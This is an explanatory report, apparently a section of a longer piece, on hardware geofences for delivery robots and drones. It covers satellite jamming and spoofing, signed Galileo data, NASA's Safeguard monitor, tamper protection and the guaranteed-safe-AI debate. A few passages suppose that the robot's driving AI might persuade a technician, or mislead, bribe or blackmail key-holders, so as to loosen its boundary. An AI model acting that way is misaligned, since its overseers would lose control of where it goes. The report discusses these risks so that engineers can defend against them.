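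Interference is heaviest near conflict zones but also occurs far from them. IATA and ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) reports a significant increase in signal loss since September 2025 over Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean. In *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, Haley and Goward (2026) describe interference involving seven ships approaching Long Beach one night in January 2026. Interference also affected aviation in the Netherlands on 9 November 2026. In *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026), RNTF says it suspects a Russian ship, though RNTF campaigns for GPS backups and so has an interest in publicising such cases.

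Aviation figures are a poor guide to the risk on a sidewalk. An aircraft at cruising altitude can pick up a transmitter hundreds of kilometres away, while hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth shield a robot on the ground. A weak jammer in a passing van may affect the robot without affecting any aircraft. The detector on the Polish coast recorded more than 84 hours of interference over several months, roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the time, and some events lasted over seven hours. Inside GNSS's *Kaliningrad Jamming and Spoofing Up Close* (2025) explains that these events did not correlate with the ones that aircraft detected. GPSPATRON recommends a network of interference detectors, which it also sells. But a Polish government article, Gov.pl's *When GPS lies* (2026), also says that people now notice interference at street level, including in parking lots and on school playgrounds. For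 most cities there seem to be no public measurements at ground level, so a delivery company would have to make its own.

### Spoofing demonstrations

Researchers have shown publicly that a false position can misdirect a machine. In June 2012 Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin spoofed a small helicopter drone at White Sands, New Mexico, while government officials watched. The drone was hovering, but its receiver showed it rising, so the autopilot flew it down. A safety pilot had to take over before it hit the ground. A year later the same group spoofed a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean with its owner's permission. No alarm sounded, and the crew steered to correct a drift that did not exist.

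In 2019 Regulus Cyber, a company that sells protection against spoofing, tested a spoofing attack on a Tesla Model 3 that was following a route with its driver-assistance system. The car behaved as if its exit were just ahead, slowing down, signalling and turning off the main road miles too early. Its cameras were still working, but the system used them to follow lanes and avoid other cars, not to check whether this was the right exit.

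Combining sensors doesn't always protect against spoofing. In 2020 Junjie Shen and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, studied positioning software for driverless cars that merges satellite fixes with laser scans and inertial measurements. In simulations based on recorded drives, spoofing the satellite fixes alone nearly always shifted the combined estimate far enough to take the car off the road. The attack worked because the software gave satellite fixes more weight when its other sources were uncertain and so less able to reveal a false fix.

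### Signed satellite data

The European satellite system Galileo lets receivers check that the navigation data in its signals, such as a satellite's orbit and clock corrections, are genuine. The service, called OSNMA, has been operational since 24 July 2025.

Galileo computes a short code, or tag, from each set of data and a secret key, and broadcasts the key only afterwards. The receiver then computes the tag itself and compares the two. It also checks that the key belongs to a chain leading back to a root key that Galileo has digitally signed. A forger who waits for the key is too late, because by then the receiver no longer accepts new data tagged with it. This works only if the receiver has its own roughly correct clock. Receivers compare at least 40 bits, so a random guess has about one chance in a trillion of passing.

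OSNMA's main gap is that it doesn't authenticate the signal's travel time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance. A genuine message that arrives a microsecond late still passes the check and makes the satellite appear 300 metres further away. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) acknowledges that the service does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming, though it helps receivers identify data that did not come from Galileo.

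OSNMA is also slow for a robot. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) sets a target of freshly authenticated data every 30 seconds, and the delivery robot covers 45 metres in that time. A receiver can keep using orbit data it has already checked, which makes the delay less of a problem. The terms of use are a bigger obstacle for safety equipment, because they limit OSNMA to purposes that can't affect human safety unless certified or otherwise legally approved systems complement it. The European Union also doesn't plan to certify receivers, so a buyer has to trust the manufacturer to implement the checks properly.

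Manufacturers are adopting OSNMA anyway. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the European Union has needed a tachograph (the device that records driving times) that uses it. This is a sensible first use because a wrong tachograph entry hurts nobody immediately, and an inspector can look into it later.

Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service would close much of the gap by authenticating the distance measurement too. Internal tests with encrypted signals began in December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, but the service was not yet available in July 2026. It won't work in real time, because the receiver downloads encrypted files from the internet and can decrypt them only with keys that Galileo broadcasts later. A robot's monitor could use the service to detect that a recent position fix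 was false, but perhaps only after the robot had crossed the boundary.

### More antennas and more constellations

A receiver with several antennas can work out the direction each signal comes from. Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, so signals that all seem to come from the same direction are probably fake. The receiver can also reduce its sensitivity in the direction of a jammer, though a strong enough jammer, or several in different directions, can still overwhelm it. The extra antennas take up space and cost money, which is a minor problem on a truck but a serious one on a small drone.

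Using several countries' satellites helps when one system has a fault and makes it harder to fake a consistent position. But all the systems use similar frequencies, and IATA cautions that extra constellations may not help against interference across the whole range. GPSPATRON's *New GNSS Interference Report Released* describes measurements near Kaliningrad from a detector on a ship that sailed out of Gdańsk between June and October 2025. Sea and Job reported that in all the major events, the detector picked up false GPS signals while interference blocked the Russian, European and Chinese systems. A receiver that used all four systems would have had only the false GPS signals left. If its software uses whatever satellites are available, it will accept the false position. The software should therefore treat the sudden loss of three systems as a warning about the fourth.

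### Positions without satellites

Inertial sensors don't need any signal from outside, so nobody can jam or spoof them by radio. Accelerometers measure changes in speed and gyroscopes measure turns. Starting from a known position, software adds up these changes to estimate where the machine has gone. Small errors add up too. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount $\beta$, the position error after $t$ seconds is

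$$e(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta t^2$$

so doubling the time quadruples the error. A cheap sensor might be off by 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity. A ground robot does better by counting wheel turns, because that error grows with the distance travelled. The table assumes a constant 1.5 metres per second and a wheel error of 2 per cent, both for illustration.

| Time without a fix | Distance driven | Error, accelerometer only | Error, wheel sensors |
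|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 15 m | 0.5 m | 0.3 m |
| 1 minute | 90 m | 18 m | 1.8 m |
| 5 minutes | 450 m | 450 m | 9 m |

Real errors can be larger. Wheels slip, and a two-degree heading error puts the robot three metres to one side after 90 metres. Airliners' inertial systems drift by only about a nautical mile an hour, but they are far too expensive and heavy for a small robot. Cheap sensors are good for bridging a short gap in satellite coverage, such as an underpass, and for detecting when a satellite fix doesn't match the robot's movement. They can't rule out a false position that drifts slowly enough to look like the sensors' own error.

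Cameras and laser scanners can provide a position by matching what they detect to a stored map. In a well-mapped street, a laser scanner can often place a vehicle within about ten centimetres, and reflections of satellite signals don't affect it. Darkness or snow can prevent a camera from finding a match, and a street may have changed since it was mapped. Some places also look alike, such as the aisles of a large warehouse. The larger problem for hardware enforcement is that the matching software is too complicated for a small monitor, and if it ran on the main computer instead, the monitor would no longer be independent.

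Ground transmitters are simpler. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, and a transmitter 200 metres away is about 100,000 times closer than a GPS satellite. If the antennas are alike, it needs only about a ten-billionth of the satellite's power to produce an equally strong signal. Even a modest local transmitter can produce a signal much stronger than a satellite's and therefore much harder to jam. NASA's Safeguard used a network of this kind, called Locata, as its second source of position. Someone has to install and maintain the transmitters, though, so they suit a port or a factory better than a delivery area that changes every month. Buildings can also block their signals from machines near the ground.

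### A bound on the error

A receiver can also estimate how large its position error might be, a process called integrity monitoring in aviation. This starts from the mismatch between satellite measurements that a fifth satellite can reveal. With a sixth, the receiver can usually identify which satellite to ignore.

It calculates a protection level from the remaining satellites' positions and expected errors. This is a distance that the true error should have only a tiny chance of exceeding without a warning, for example one in ten million. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one metre, 95 per cent of them are within two metres, but the one-in-ten-million bound is 5.3 metres. This bound can replace the fixed position error in the geofence's buffer formula.

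The delivery robot's buffer then comes to 7.2 metres under open sky. If trees or buildings raise the bound to 20 metres, the buffer grows to about 22, and the robot has to stop further from the edge. In the middle of a large zone, the robot can keep moving because even a poor fix is enough to confirm that it is inside. A single fixed buffer would be either larger than needed under open sky or too small beside a tall building.

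The error bound is reliable only when its assumptions hold. The usual method was designed for aircraft, which have a clear view of the sky and rarely face more than one faulty satellite at a time. On a city street, reflections can corrupt several signals at once. Spoofing is worse, because if the false signals all agree on a wrong position, the receiver finds no mismatch and reports a small error bound. Integrity monitoring protects well against accidental faults, but a small bound doesn't show that the signals are genuine.

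### Timing a reply

Distance bounding takes a different approach and relies on the speed of light. A verifier sends a random number to a device, which immediately returns an answer that only it could have computed, because it holds a secret key. The verifier measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes $t$ seconds, the distance is at most

$$D \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

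A round trip of one millisecond puts the device within 150 kilometres. The device can delay its answer to seem further away, but it can't seem closer, because it can't answer a random number before receiving it. This guarantee fails if someone copies the device's key to a computer next to the verifier, since that computer can answer instead.

The best-known proposed use is for AI chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the export controls provide no way to detect chips diverted through third countries. A server in Singapore could time replies from a chip that is supposed to be in a nearby data centre. Even at the speed of light, a reply that arrives five milliseconds after the request must come from within 750 kilometres, so the chip can't be in mainland China. Signals in fibre-optic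 cables travel at about two-thirds of that speed and seldom take the shortest path, so the chip is probably much closer. Network delays can't help a smuggled chip pass the check, though they can cause a chip that is in the right place to fail it.

Congress has been considering a requirement to verify chip locations since May 2025, when lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Within a year of becoming law, the bill would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. An inspection could count as such a mechanism. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, which would give smugglers time to move chips around. In mid-November 2026, the bill was not yet law,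 and lawmakers were negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill, whose final text Rehman expected in December.

The strictest option in the draft would make a chip signal its location when it comes online. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes a related Nvidia tool, Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres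 and could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

A location check that is only accurate to the country is far too coarse for a robot. To place the delivery robot within five metres, the verifier would have to measure a round trip of 33 nanoseconds. Delays on an ordinary internet connection can easily vary by a tenth of a millisecond, which corresponds to an error of 15 kilometres. A robot also needs a check every second or so because it moves, whereas an occasional check may be enough for a chip in a data centre.

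The method becomes useful for robots if the two ends are close together and communicate directly by radio. Short-range radio chips, like those in some digital car keys, can measure distance to within tens of centimetres. A delivery company could put a beacon at the centre of a zone and have the robot's monitor send it challenges. If a valid answer comes back quickly enough, the robot is within, say, 250 metres of the beacon. Interference could only make the robot seem too far away, and then it would stop. The scheme protects a circular stay-in zone very well, provided nobody moves the beacon or steals its key. It can't protect a stay-out zone, because anyone who blocked or delayed the beacon's answer would make the robot seem far from the forbidden site.

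### Stopping when the position is doubtful

A robot's position will sometimes be in doubt, whichever sources it uses. For most ground robots, the safer response is to stop, as a robot mower does when it loses its permission signal.

But this rule also gives anyone with a jammer a way to halt the robot. A thief could stop it in a quiet street to steal the parcels, or a competitor could keep a whole fleet from moving. Stronger geofences don't help, because the attack depends on the geofence working. False positions can have a similar effect. Since 2016, receivers near the Kremlin have at times reported their position as Vnukovo airport, nearly 30 kilometres away. The usual explanation is that somebody wants drones with built-in airport restrictions to land or refuse to take off.

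The disruption may continue after the interference ends. IATA found that aircraft receivers often need more than 30 minutes to recover. A robot could wait that long on a sidewalk, but not on a railway crossing.

Engineers can reduce the number of stops by letting the robot continue on its other sensors while its error bound grows. For example, a robot might be driving parallel to a boundary 35 metres away, with an error of three metres, when it loses its fix. Using only the cheap accelerometer from the table, it could continue for a little over a minute before the growing error used up its margin. Wheel sensors would give it much longer. A robot close to the edge would have to stop almost immediately, so a jammer near a boundary could still force robots there to stop.

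The operator will also be under pressure to relax the rule. The monitor described earlier cuts the power when the last fix is older than a limit $T$. If jamming halts the robots several times a week, raising $T$ from two seconds to a minute would end most of the complaints. It would also let a robot drive 90 metres without a fix. If the monitor has no other source of position, nothing would stop the robot from crossing the boundary during that minute.

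## Can the boundary be kept out of reach of the robot's software?

Raising the limit $T$ from two seconds to a minute weakens the boundary without any change to the hardware. An operator can do this, and so could the driving software if it had access to that setting. Keeping the boundary out of the software's reach therefore means protecting everything the monitor relies on, including individual settings. The best-documented attempt is Safeguard, NASA's add-on geofence for drones.

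### A simple system that limits a complicated one

Safeguard uses a design called Simplex, which Lui Sha and two colleagues described in 1998. A complicated controller runs the machine, and a very simple system, which engineers have checked thoroughly, keeps it within limits. Unlike Anderson's reference monitor, which checks every request, the simple system interferes only near a limit. Dill and colleagues favor this approach for drones mainly because of cost. Bringing every system on a cheap drone up to aviation standards would be far too expensive, but certifying a small program that only watches the boundary might be affordable. If regulators could rely on that program to keep a drone over empty fields, they could relax some other requirements.

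In *SAFEGUARD Progress and Test Results for A Reliable Independent On-board Safety Net*, Young, Dill and colleagues describe three boundaries for each stay-in or stay-out zone. The hard boundary is the line the drone must never cross. The terminate boundary lies a distance $\varepsilon$ short of it, where $\varepsilon$ is the furthest the drone could travel once termination begins. The warning boundary lies further back, at a distance set by $\varepsilon$ times $\rho$, a factor greater than one that the operator chooses.

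For a multicopter that simply falls when its motors stop, a rough estimate is

$$\varepsilon \approx v\sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

where $v$ is its horizontal speed, $h$ its height and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. A fall from 30 metres takes about 2.5 seconds, so $\varepsilon$ is about 5 metres at 2 metres per second and 20 metres at 8. If $\rho$ is 1.5, the faster drone gets its warning 30 metres out. Safeguard uses data about the particular drone and recalculates these distances throughout the flight.

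Safeguard has two separate output lines, each of which carries only "compliant" or "violation". The warning line usually goes to the autopilot, which can then turn the drone back. The terminate line goes to a separate mechanism, such as a switch that cuts the motors or a parachute release. A working drone that gets too close to the boundary loses a few seconds turning back, and the terminate mechanism brings down only drones that fail to respond to the warning.

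The independent geofence that Stevens and Atkins simulated in 2016 has no terminate line. It has its own sensors, processor and software, but it works by correcting the guidance commands sent to the autopilot's controller, so the corrections have no effect if that controller has failed.

*Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues, 2018) describes a runaway drone whose working flight software kept it in the air while the operator had no control over it. The paper proposes a mechanical device that cuts off part of each propeller. Software can't undo the cut, and the drone is left with so little lift that it has to land.

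### The proof and the flight tests

Safeguard has its own satellite receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter, and can also use the Locata ground transmitters where satellite reception is poor. It runs both polygon tests described earlier, ray casting and winding numbers.

NASA used formal verification to check the boundary calculations. In this method, engineers specify mathematically what an algorithm should do and prove that it does so, using software to check each step of the proof. Unlike testing, a proof covers every possible input. The work also revealed polygon shapes that could have caused errors.

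Dill and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their proofs. They proved many core functions correct, including the check on whether a line crosses an edge, but not the whole ray-casting method. Proving that would probably require a notoriously difficult theorem about closed curves. The proofs also treat coordinates as exact, whereas a computer rounds them. In the common 32-bit format, a distance of 6,400 kilometres (roughly the Earth's radius) changes in steps of half a metre. In the 64-bit format, the steps are about a nanometre. To check the effect of rounding, NASA ran the program on 500 polygons with 200 test points each. Wherever the program and the mathematical version disagreed, the engineers checked that the point lay very close to an edge.

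The first flight tests covered only detection. NASA put Safeguard on a drone without connecting it to any other system, and flew the drone repeatedly across the edge of a rectangular stay-in zone. Safeguard gave no false alarms and missed no crossings. Young and colleagues mention "a series" of these tests but don't say how many, and the failure rate the tests can rule out depends on that number. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (with 95 per cent confidence), so 30 crossings without a failure would only rule out rates above 10 per cent.

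In another test, an eight-rotor drone flew along a road, 30 metres up at 8 metres per second, towards a stay-out zone above an intersection. NASA had set the warning line to trigger a "bounce", in which the drone stops and backs away. The drone bounced, approached again and bounced twice more. It was slower on the later attempts, so it got closer to the zone before each warning.

NASA then simulated an autopilot failure on the same route. The drone did not respond to the warning and flew on to the terminate boundary, where Safeguard's signal made it land before it could enter the zone.

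This test is the closest of the three to a hijacked or uncooperative machine. However, the terminate line triggered an automatic landing, as it did in many of the tests, because cutting the power would have damaged the drones. A landing needs working motors and something to control them, probably the drone's own flight controller. The test shows that Safeguard activated the terminate line in time, but not that it could bring down a drone whose controller had failed. NASA's *Crashing into Safe Autonomous Flight* describes a more demanding test, in which the terminate function shut the drone down and it fell into a net.

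### Few signs of a market

NASA was looking for companies to license Safeguard by May 2018, when Tech Briefs (2018) reported that the prototype weighed about a pound. That is heavy for a small drone, though Young and colleagues thought a rugged version could weigh half as much. NASA also announced a contest for small businesses whose drones would fly with Safeguard on board. Official notices from NASA (2022) and NASA (2024) still invited licensees, and replies to the second were due in April 2025. NASA could grant non-exclusive licences, so a company may already have taken one. But six years of advertising suggests weak demand, probably because no rule required drone makers to buy such a device.

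A similar NASA device for rockets has done much better. Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* describes a small, separate unit that tracks a rocket and automatically ends its flight if the rocket breaks programmed rules. Commercial companies and the military both use it, and NASA gives the design to American organisations for free. The extra weight and price hardly matter on a rocket, and launch authorities generally require a way to destroy a large rocket that strays.

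### Duplicate channels and safe torque off

Makers of ground robots can buy much of what they need from suppliers of factory equipment. In a typical safety-rated controller, two processors read duplicate inputs, run the same safety program and compare results. If the results differ, or one processor stops responding, the controller switches its outputs off.

Those outputs can trigger safe torque off, a function included in many industrial motor drives. The usual kind of electric motor turns only while transistors in the drive switch its current in a precise pattern. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals in hardware, so the motor gets no driving power even if the main computer keeps commanding full speed. The function doesn't brake the motor, so the robot still needs a spring-loaded brake.

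Duplicate channels help only if they fail separately. Suppose each channel has a probability $p$ of being out of action when needed, and a share $\beta$ of those failures affects both at once. The chance that neither works is then roughly

$$P \approx p^2 + \beta p$$

With $p$ at one in a thousand and $\beta$ at 2 per cent, the first term is one in a million and the second is 20 in a million. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from causes the channels share, such as the failure of a shared power supply, a bug in the program both run, or a wrong map, which always affects both.

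The position fix is another weak point. Factory safety controllers take their inputs from emergency buttons, laser scanners and wheel sensors built to reliability standards similar to the controllers' own. Few satellite receivers have a comparable rating, so a robot with an excellent controller and motor drive can still depend on a position that neither can verify.

### European containment rules for drones

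In the European Union, operators of higher-risk drone flights usually have to carry out a risk assessment called SORA, which covers the neighbouring ground and airspace as well as the planned flight area. The first version that European regulators adopted required "enhanced containment" if, for example, there was a crowd next to the flight area. The chance of the drone leaving the planned volume had to be below one in 10,000 per flight hour, and it had to be impossible for a single failure to take the drone beyond the safety buffer around that volume. Developers also had to follow a recognised standard for any software or electronics whose errors could directly send the drone past the buffer. A later version grades containment as low, medium or high, depending on the risk in the neighbouring areas.

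A separate termination unit is an obvious way to meet the single-failure condition, since a faulty autopilot then can't take the drone out of the buffer on its own. European product rules are more explicit for C6 drones, a class intended for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The pilot must be able to end the flight by a means independent of both the flight controls and the geofence.

The numerical limit is fairly lenient. A company with 100 drones, each flying 500 hours a year, could meet it even if its drones left their planned volumes up to five times a year. The EU's Machinery Regulation sets no comparable figure for ground robots. More importantly, a failure rate per flight hour describes accidents and doesn't cover someone deliberately loading a false map.

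### What stays within reach

Even a separate monitor needs a map from outside, and giving it a wrong map is the easiest way to defeat it. Safeguard's operator loads the map before the flight, following aviation standards that require a record of every change, so an inspector can trace each coordinate to its source. A delivery company can also sign each map, as Wang and colleagues do with their rules. The secret signing key stays off the robot, and the monitor holds only the public key, which checks signatures, so the monitor rejects the map if the driving AI has altered even one coordinate.

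An old map keeps its valid signature, so the monitor must also remember the latest version it has accepted and refuse earlier ones. A signature will also be valid if a clerk entered the school yard's coordinates wrongly, so someone else should check the map against the ground before anyone signs it. The other settings need the same protection, because Safeguard also loads figures describing how the drone moves, and a false figure could halve $\varepsilon$ without changing any line on the map.

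Anyone who can replace the monitor's program controls the boundary. The monitor can accept only signed updates, check its program again at every startup, and block changes unless a technician is holding down a switch inside the case. The AI driving the robot can't press the switch, but it might persuade the technician to press it. The manufacturer could instead store the program in memory that nobody can rewrite, but then any mistake in it stays for the life of the robot.

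If the monitor shares a power supply with the main computer, a fault in that supply can switch off both. The motor relay must open when that happens, and a small battery lets the monitor record what went wrong. Designers may also want to share sensors to save money, because good receivers are expensive. Dill and colleagues accept that Safeguard's functions could run inside a drone's own system if the drone had a high-grade receiver, but they warn that losing independence would reduce assurance. When Young and colleagues described Safeguard in 2017, NASA still planned to test how well it resisted interference and how far it depended on other systems.

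Technicians need access to diagnose faults, but a diagnostic port may give anyone who uses it complete control. The manufacturer can disable the port before sale, or require a key and log each use. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest using sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, and electric and magnetic fields to detect someone opening the case. A device that detects tampering would erase its secret keys or blow a fuse. If the robot needs those keys to release power to its motors, erasing them stops it from moving.

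This defence gives vandals a way to disable robots, a risk that Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge. On a sidewalk, high kerbs and curious children could trigger the sensors by accident. The manufacturer has to make the sensors tolerant enough to ignore ordinary knocks, which also makes them more likely to miss a careful intruder.

The people who hold the signing keys remain. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and warn that giving a small group too much power makes its members targets. The usual defence is to require several signatures. Suppose any two of three managers can approve a map, and each has a 5 per cent chance of approving a bad one. The chance that at least two do so is

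$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

with $q = 0.05$. But this assumes that they judge independently. If all three read the same misleading summary, perhaps written by the AI that wants the change, they may all sign.

Staff may also weaken a lock because it is inconvenient. Tegmark and Omohundro repeat the claim that for 15 years the code guarding American nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was eight zeros. The US Air Force has denied this.

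### Can anyone prove a physical device safe?

Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to extend proof from programs to hardware, including the sensors that detect tampering. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader approach with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification within that model. For the delivery robot, the model would cover how the robot moves and brakes, and the specification would be that the robot must not cross the boundary.

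Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that such proofs apply to models, not to the physical world. His example was NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had proved that its onboard software was free of certain internal errors. They had not proved anything about the landing, or even that the software would keep working if a transistor was defective. Dickson also asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them was the one in the proof, with the same wiring, no manufacturing defects and no hidden way in.

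A rough calculation shows how much this matters for a geofence. The chance that it fails when needed is at most the sum of the chances that each part fails:

$$P \le p_{\text{map}} + p_{\text{fix}} + p_{\text{code}} + p_{\text{stop}}$$

If the map and the position fix are each wrong one time in 1,000, and the program and the stopping hardware each fail one time in 10,000, the total failure rate is 2.2 in 1,000. A perfect proof of the program would reduce it to 2.1 in 1,000.

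Supporters of the approach have several replies. One, from Martinez Suñe, is that Dalrymple and colleagues do not promise a zero failure rate, since their specifications can allow a small probability of harm. This is a fair account of their position, though Tegmark and Omohundro had written in more absolute terms.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a model can be reliable without being exact, provided it errs on the safe side. The estimate of $\varepsilon$ above does not meet this standard, because air resistance prolongs the fall and a strong tailwind can carry the drone further. If engineers can establish that the fall never takes more than four seconds and that the drone never exceeds 12 metres per second over the ground, then 48 metres is a safe limit, even though most drones would land much closer. NASA considered a similar approach, using deliberately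 high estimates of the wind. However, the drone cannot use a 48-metre strip along every edge, which might leave it nowhere to fly in a small zone.

Ammann also argues that proofs need to cover only a short time ahead. In a version called black-box Simplex, the simple system checks only that it could still rescue the machine after the complicated controller's next move, so it doesn't have to predict the AI's whole route. If the delivery robot's monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel 15 centimetres between checks. The monitor then only has to confirm that the robot is more than 5.05 metres from the edge, which is the 4.9-metre buffer plus those 15 centimetres.

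A further monitor could detect when the world departs from the model and switch to a more cautious mode. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had criticised the approach in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, liked this idea but replied that such monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. His objection to the word "guarantee" is fair, but it still makes sense as engineering to prove what one can and monitor the rest.

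Ammann gives a weaker answer about the machine in front of us. Cryptography can tie a proof to a particular device, but Ammann accepts that we must still trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) proposes a project that would test the dispute directly: building a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that this would fail. The terms under discussion called for a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026, followed by expert attempts to pick the lock by the end of 2027. A lock has a much simpler job than a robot, but it is still hard to define "picking" in a way that covers every trick. It is hard to define tampering with a geofence monitor's sealed case for the same reason.

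Dickson's argument is convincing for the robot as a whole but much less convincing as a reason not to verify the monitor's program. The sum above treats failures as random. A worn relay fails on one robot at a time, but an attacker who finds a mistake in the program may be able to use it against every robot in the fleet. Proof is most valuable against that kind of failure.

### What better AI changes

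AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Tegmark (2025), in a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. When AI had to write both the program and its proof, it succeeded 82 per cent of the time in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but only 27 per cent in Lean, a language that mathematicians use for proofs. AI systems have become much better at mathematics since then. Verifying the few hundred lines of a geofence monitor is now a small job, and engineers can reasonably try to verify the larger programs around it, such as the receiver's software. They don't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a program of about 300 lines can check it.

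People still have to get the specification right. A flawless proof doesn't help if the specification contains the rule "stop if the fix is outside the zone", because that rule lets a robot without a position fix keep driving. AI can help people look for such omissions, but someone has to decide what the robot should do in each case.

The same progress helps attackers, because AI is now good at finding flaws in widely used software, and those flaws may lie just outside the verified code. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* described five new vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries known for their formal verification. CE Labs, which develops the libraries, answered that nobody had found a bug in the verified code itself. Even if CE Labs is right, a company that used the libraries to check signed maps would have had to worry about the vulnerabilities,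 because its monitor would run the unverified parts too.

Easier attacks strengthen the case for a small monitor with few inputs, but they also make it riskier to build one that nobody can update. If an AI finds a flaw in a monitor with permanent memory, the company has to replace the hardware in every robot. If the monitor accepts updates, the company can fix the flaw within days, but attackers can also target the update system. A sensible compromise is to build the short program that checks signatures and compares positions permanently into hardware, after proving it correct, and to allow signed updates for the rest. The receiver's software would be in the updatable part, so an attacker who got past the update checks could still feed the monitor a false position.

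## Can the machine be stopped in time, and is stopping safe?

Even a monitor that nobody can alter depends on the machine's brakes. If it triggers them too late, the machine crosses the boundary, and a stop in the wrong place may hurt someone.

### How much room a machine needs

The buffer formula given earlier follows from simple mechanics. A machine moving at speed $v$ covers a distance $vt$ during the delay $t$ before its brakes work. Braking at a rate $a$ then takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, which adds $v^2/2a$, and the position error $e$ comes on top:

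$$b = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e$$

The table applies this to an electric scooter and a small robot, both with a one-second delay and a position error of five metres.

| | Scooter | Small robot |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 7 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Braking | 2 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| Distance during the delay | 7 m | 1.5 m |
| Braking distance | 12.25 m | 0.75 m |
| Position error | 5 m | 5 m |
| Buffer | about 24 m | about 7 m |

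Half of the scooter's buffer is braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed. At 3.5 metres per second, the scooter would need a total buffer of less than 12 metres. On a 10 per cent downhill slope, gravity cancels about half the braking, and the buffer at full speed grows to about 36 metres.

More than two-thirds of the robot's buffer is position error, so better brakes would hardly help. In a yard of 15 by 20 metres, a robot that has to stay 7.25 metres from every edge can use only a strip of 0.5 by 5.5 metres, less than 1 per cent of the yard. Most living rooms have no point that far from a wall, so a closed door is a better boundary indoors. Ordinary satellite positioning can therefore keep a small robot in a neighbourhood, but not in a garden or out of a bedroom. A correction service that reduced the error to two centimetres would shrink the buffer to about 2.3 metres and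 let the robot use just over half the yard.

A one-second delay is realistic for cheap equipment. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (Azeem, Tareen and Ullah, 2026) reports a total delay of 1,033 milliseconds for a small drone. About 1,000 of those came from its GPS module, which updated only once a second. A faster processor would make almost no difference, but ten GPS updates a second, with everything else unchanged, would cut the delay to about 0.13 seconds and the scooter's buffer to 18 metres.

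Switzerland's civil aviation office, FOCA, has a similar formula for drones. Its *How to apply for an operational authorization based on SORA* gives the example of a multicopter flying at 10 metres per second. It allows three metres for satellite error, three for the drone's failure to hold its position exactly, one for map error, ten for a one-second reaction and 5.1 for stopping, for a total of 22.1 metres. The reaction distance can be smaller if the geofence acts automatically. Operators who prefer a rule of thumb can allow ten seconds of flight at cruising speed, which would be 100 metres here.

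A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so it has to turn. In FOCA's example, a drone flying at 30 metres per second needs about 159 metres for the turn and 196 in total.

### Cutting the power in the air

A multicopter whose motors stop keeps moving forward while it falls. The drone in the earlier example, flying at 8 metres per second at a height of 30 metres, would fall for about 2.5 seconds and travel roughly 20 metres forward, ignoring drag and wind.

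With the same one-second delay and five-metre error as before, the drone would have to be about 33 metres from the boundary when the monitor detects the problem. With working motors, it could tilt back 45 degrees and stop in a little over three metres, so 16 metres would be enough. Cutting the power takes twice as much room because the drone can brake only with its motors.

The fall is dangerous too. Without drag, the drone would hit the ground at about 90 kilometres per hour. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report SUI-9903* describes the crash of a delivery drone with a maximum weight of 13.2 kilograms. Kindergarten children and two teachers watched from about 50 metres away, and none heard a warning signal.

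A parachute softens the landing but can carry the drone further. Suppose it takes one second to open, the drone then sinks at five metres per second, and the wind blows at five metres per second towards the boundary. From 30 metres up, the drone travels about 38 metres horizontally, nearly twice as far as in free fall. A fixed-wing drone with its engine off may glide further still. FOCA accepts a landing buffer roughly as wide as the drone's flying height if the termination system also locks the rudder so that the aircraft can't glide. Locking the rudder keeps the crash close to the planned area but makes it more violent.

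### Correcting commands instead of stopping

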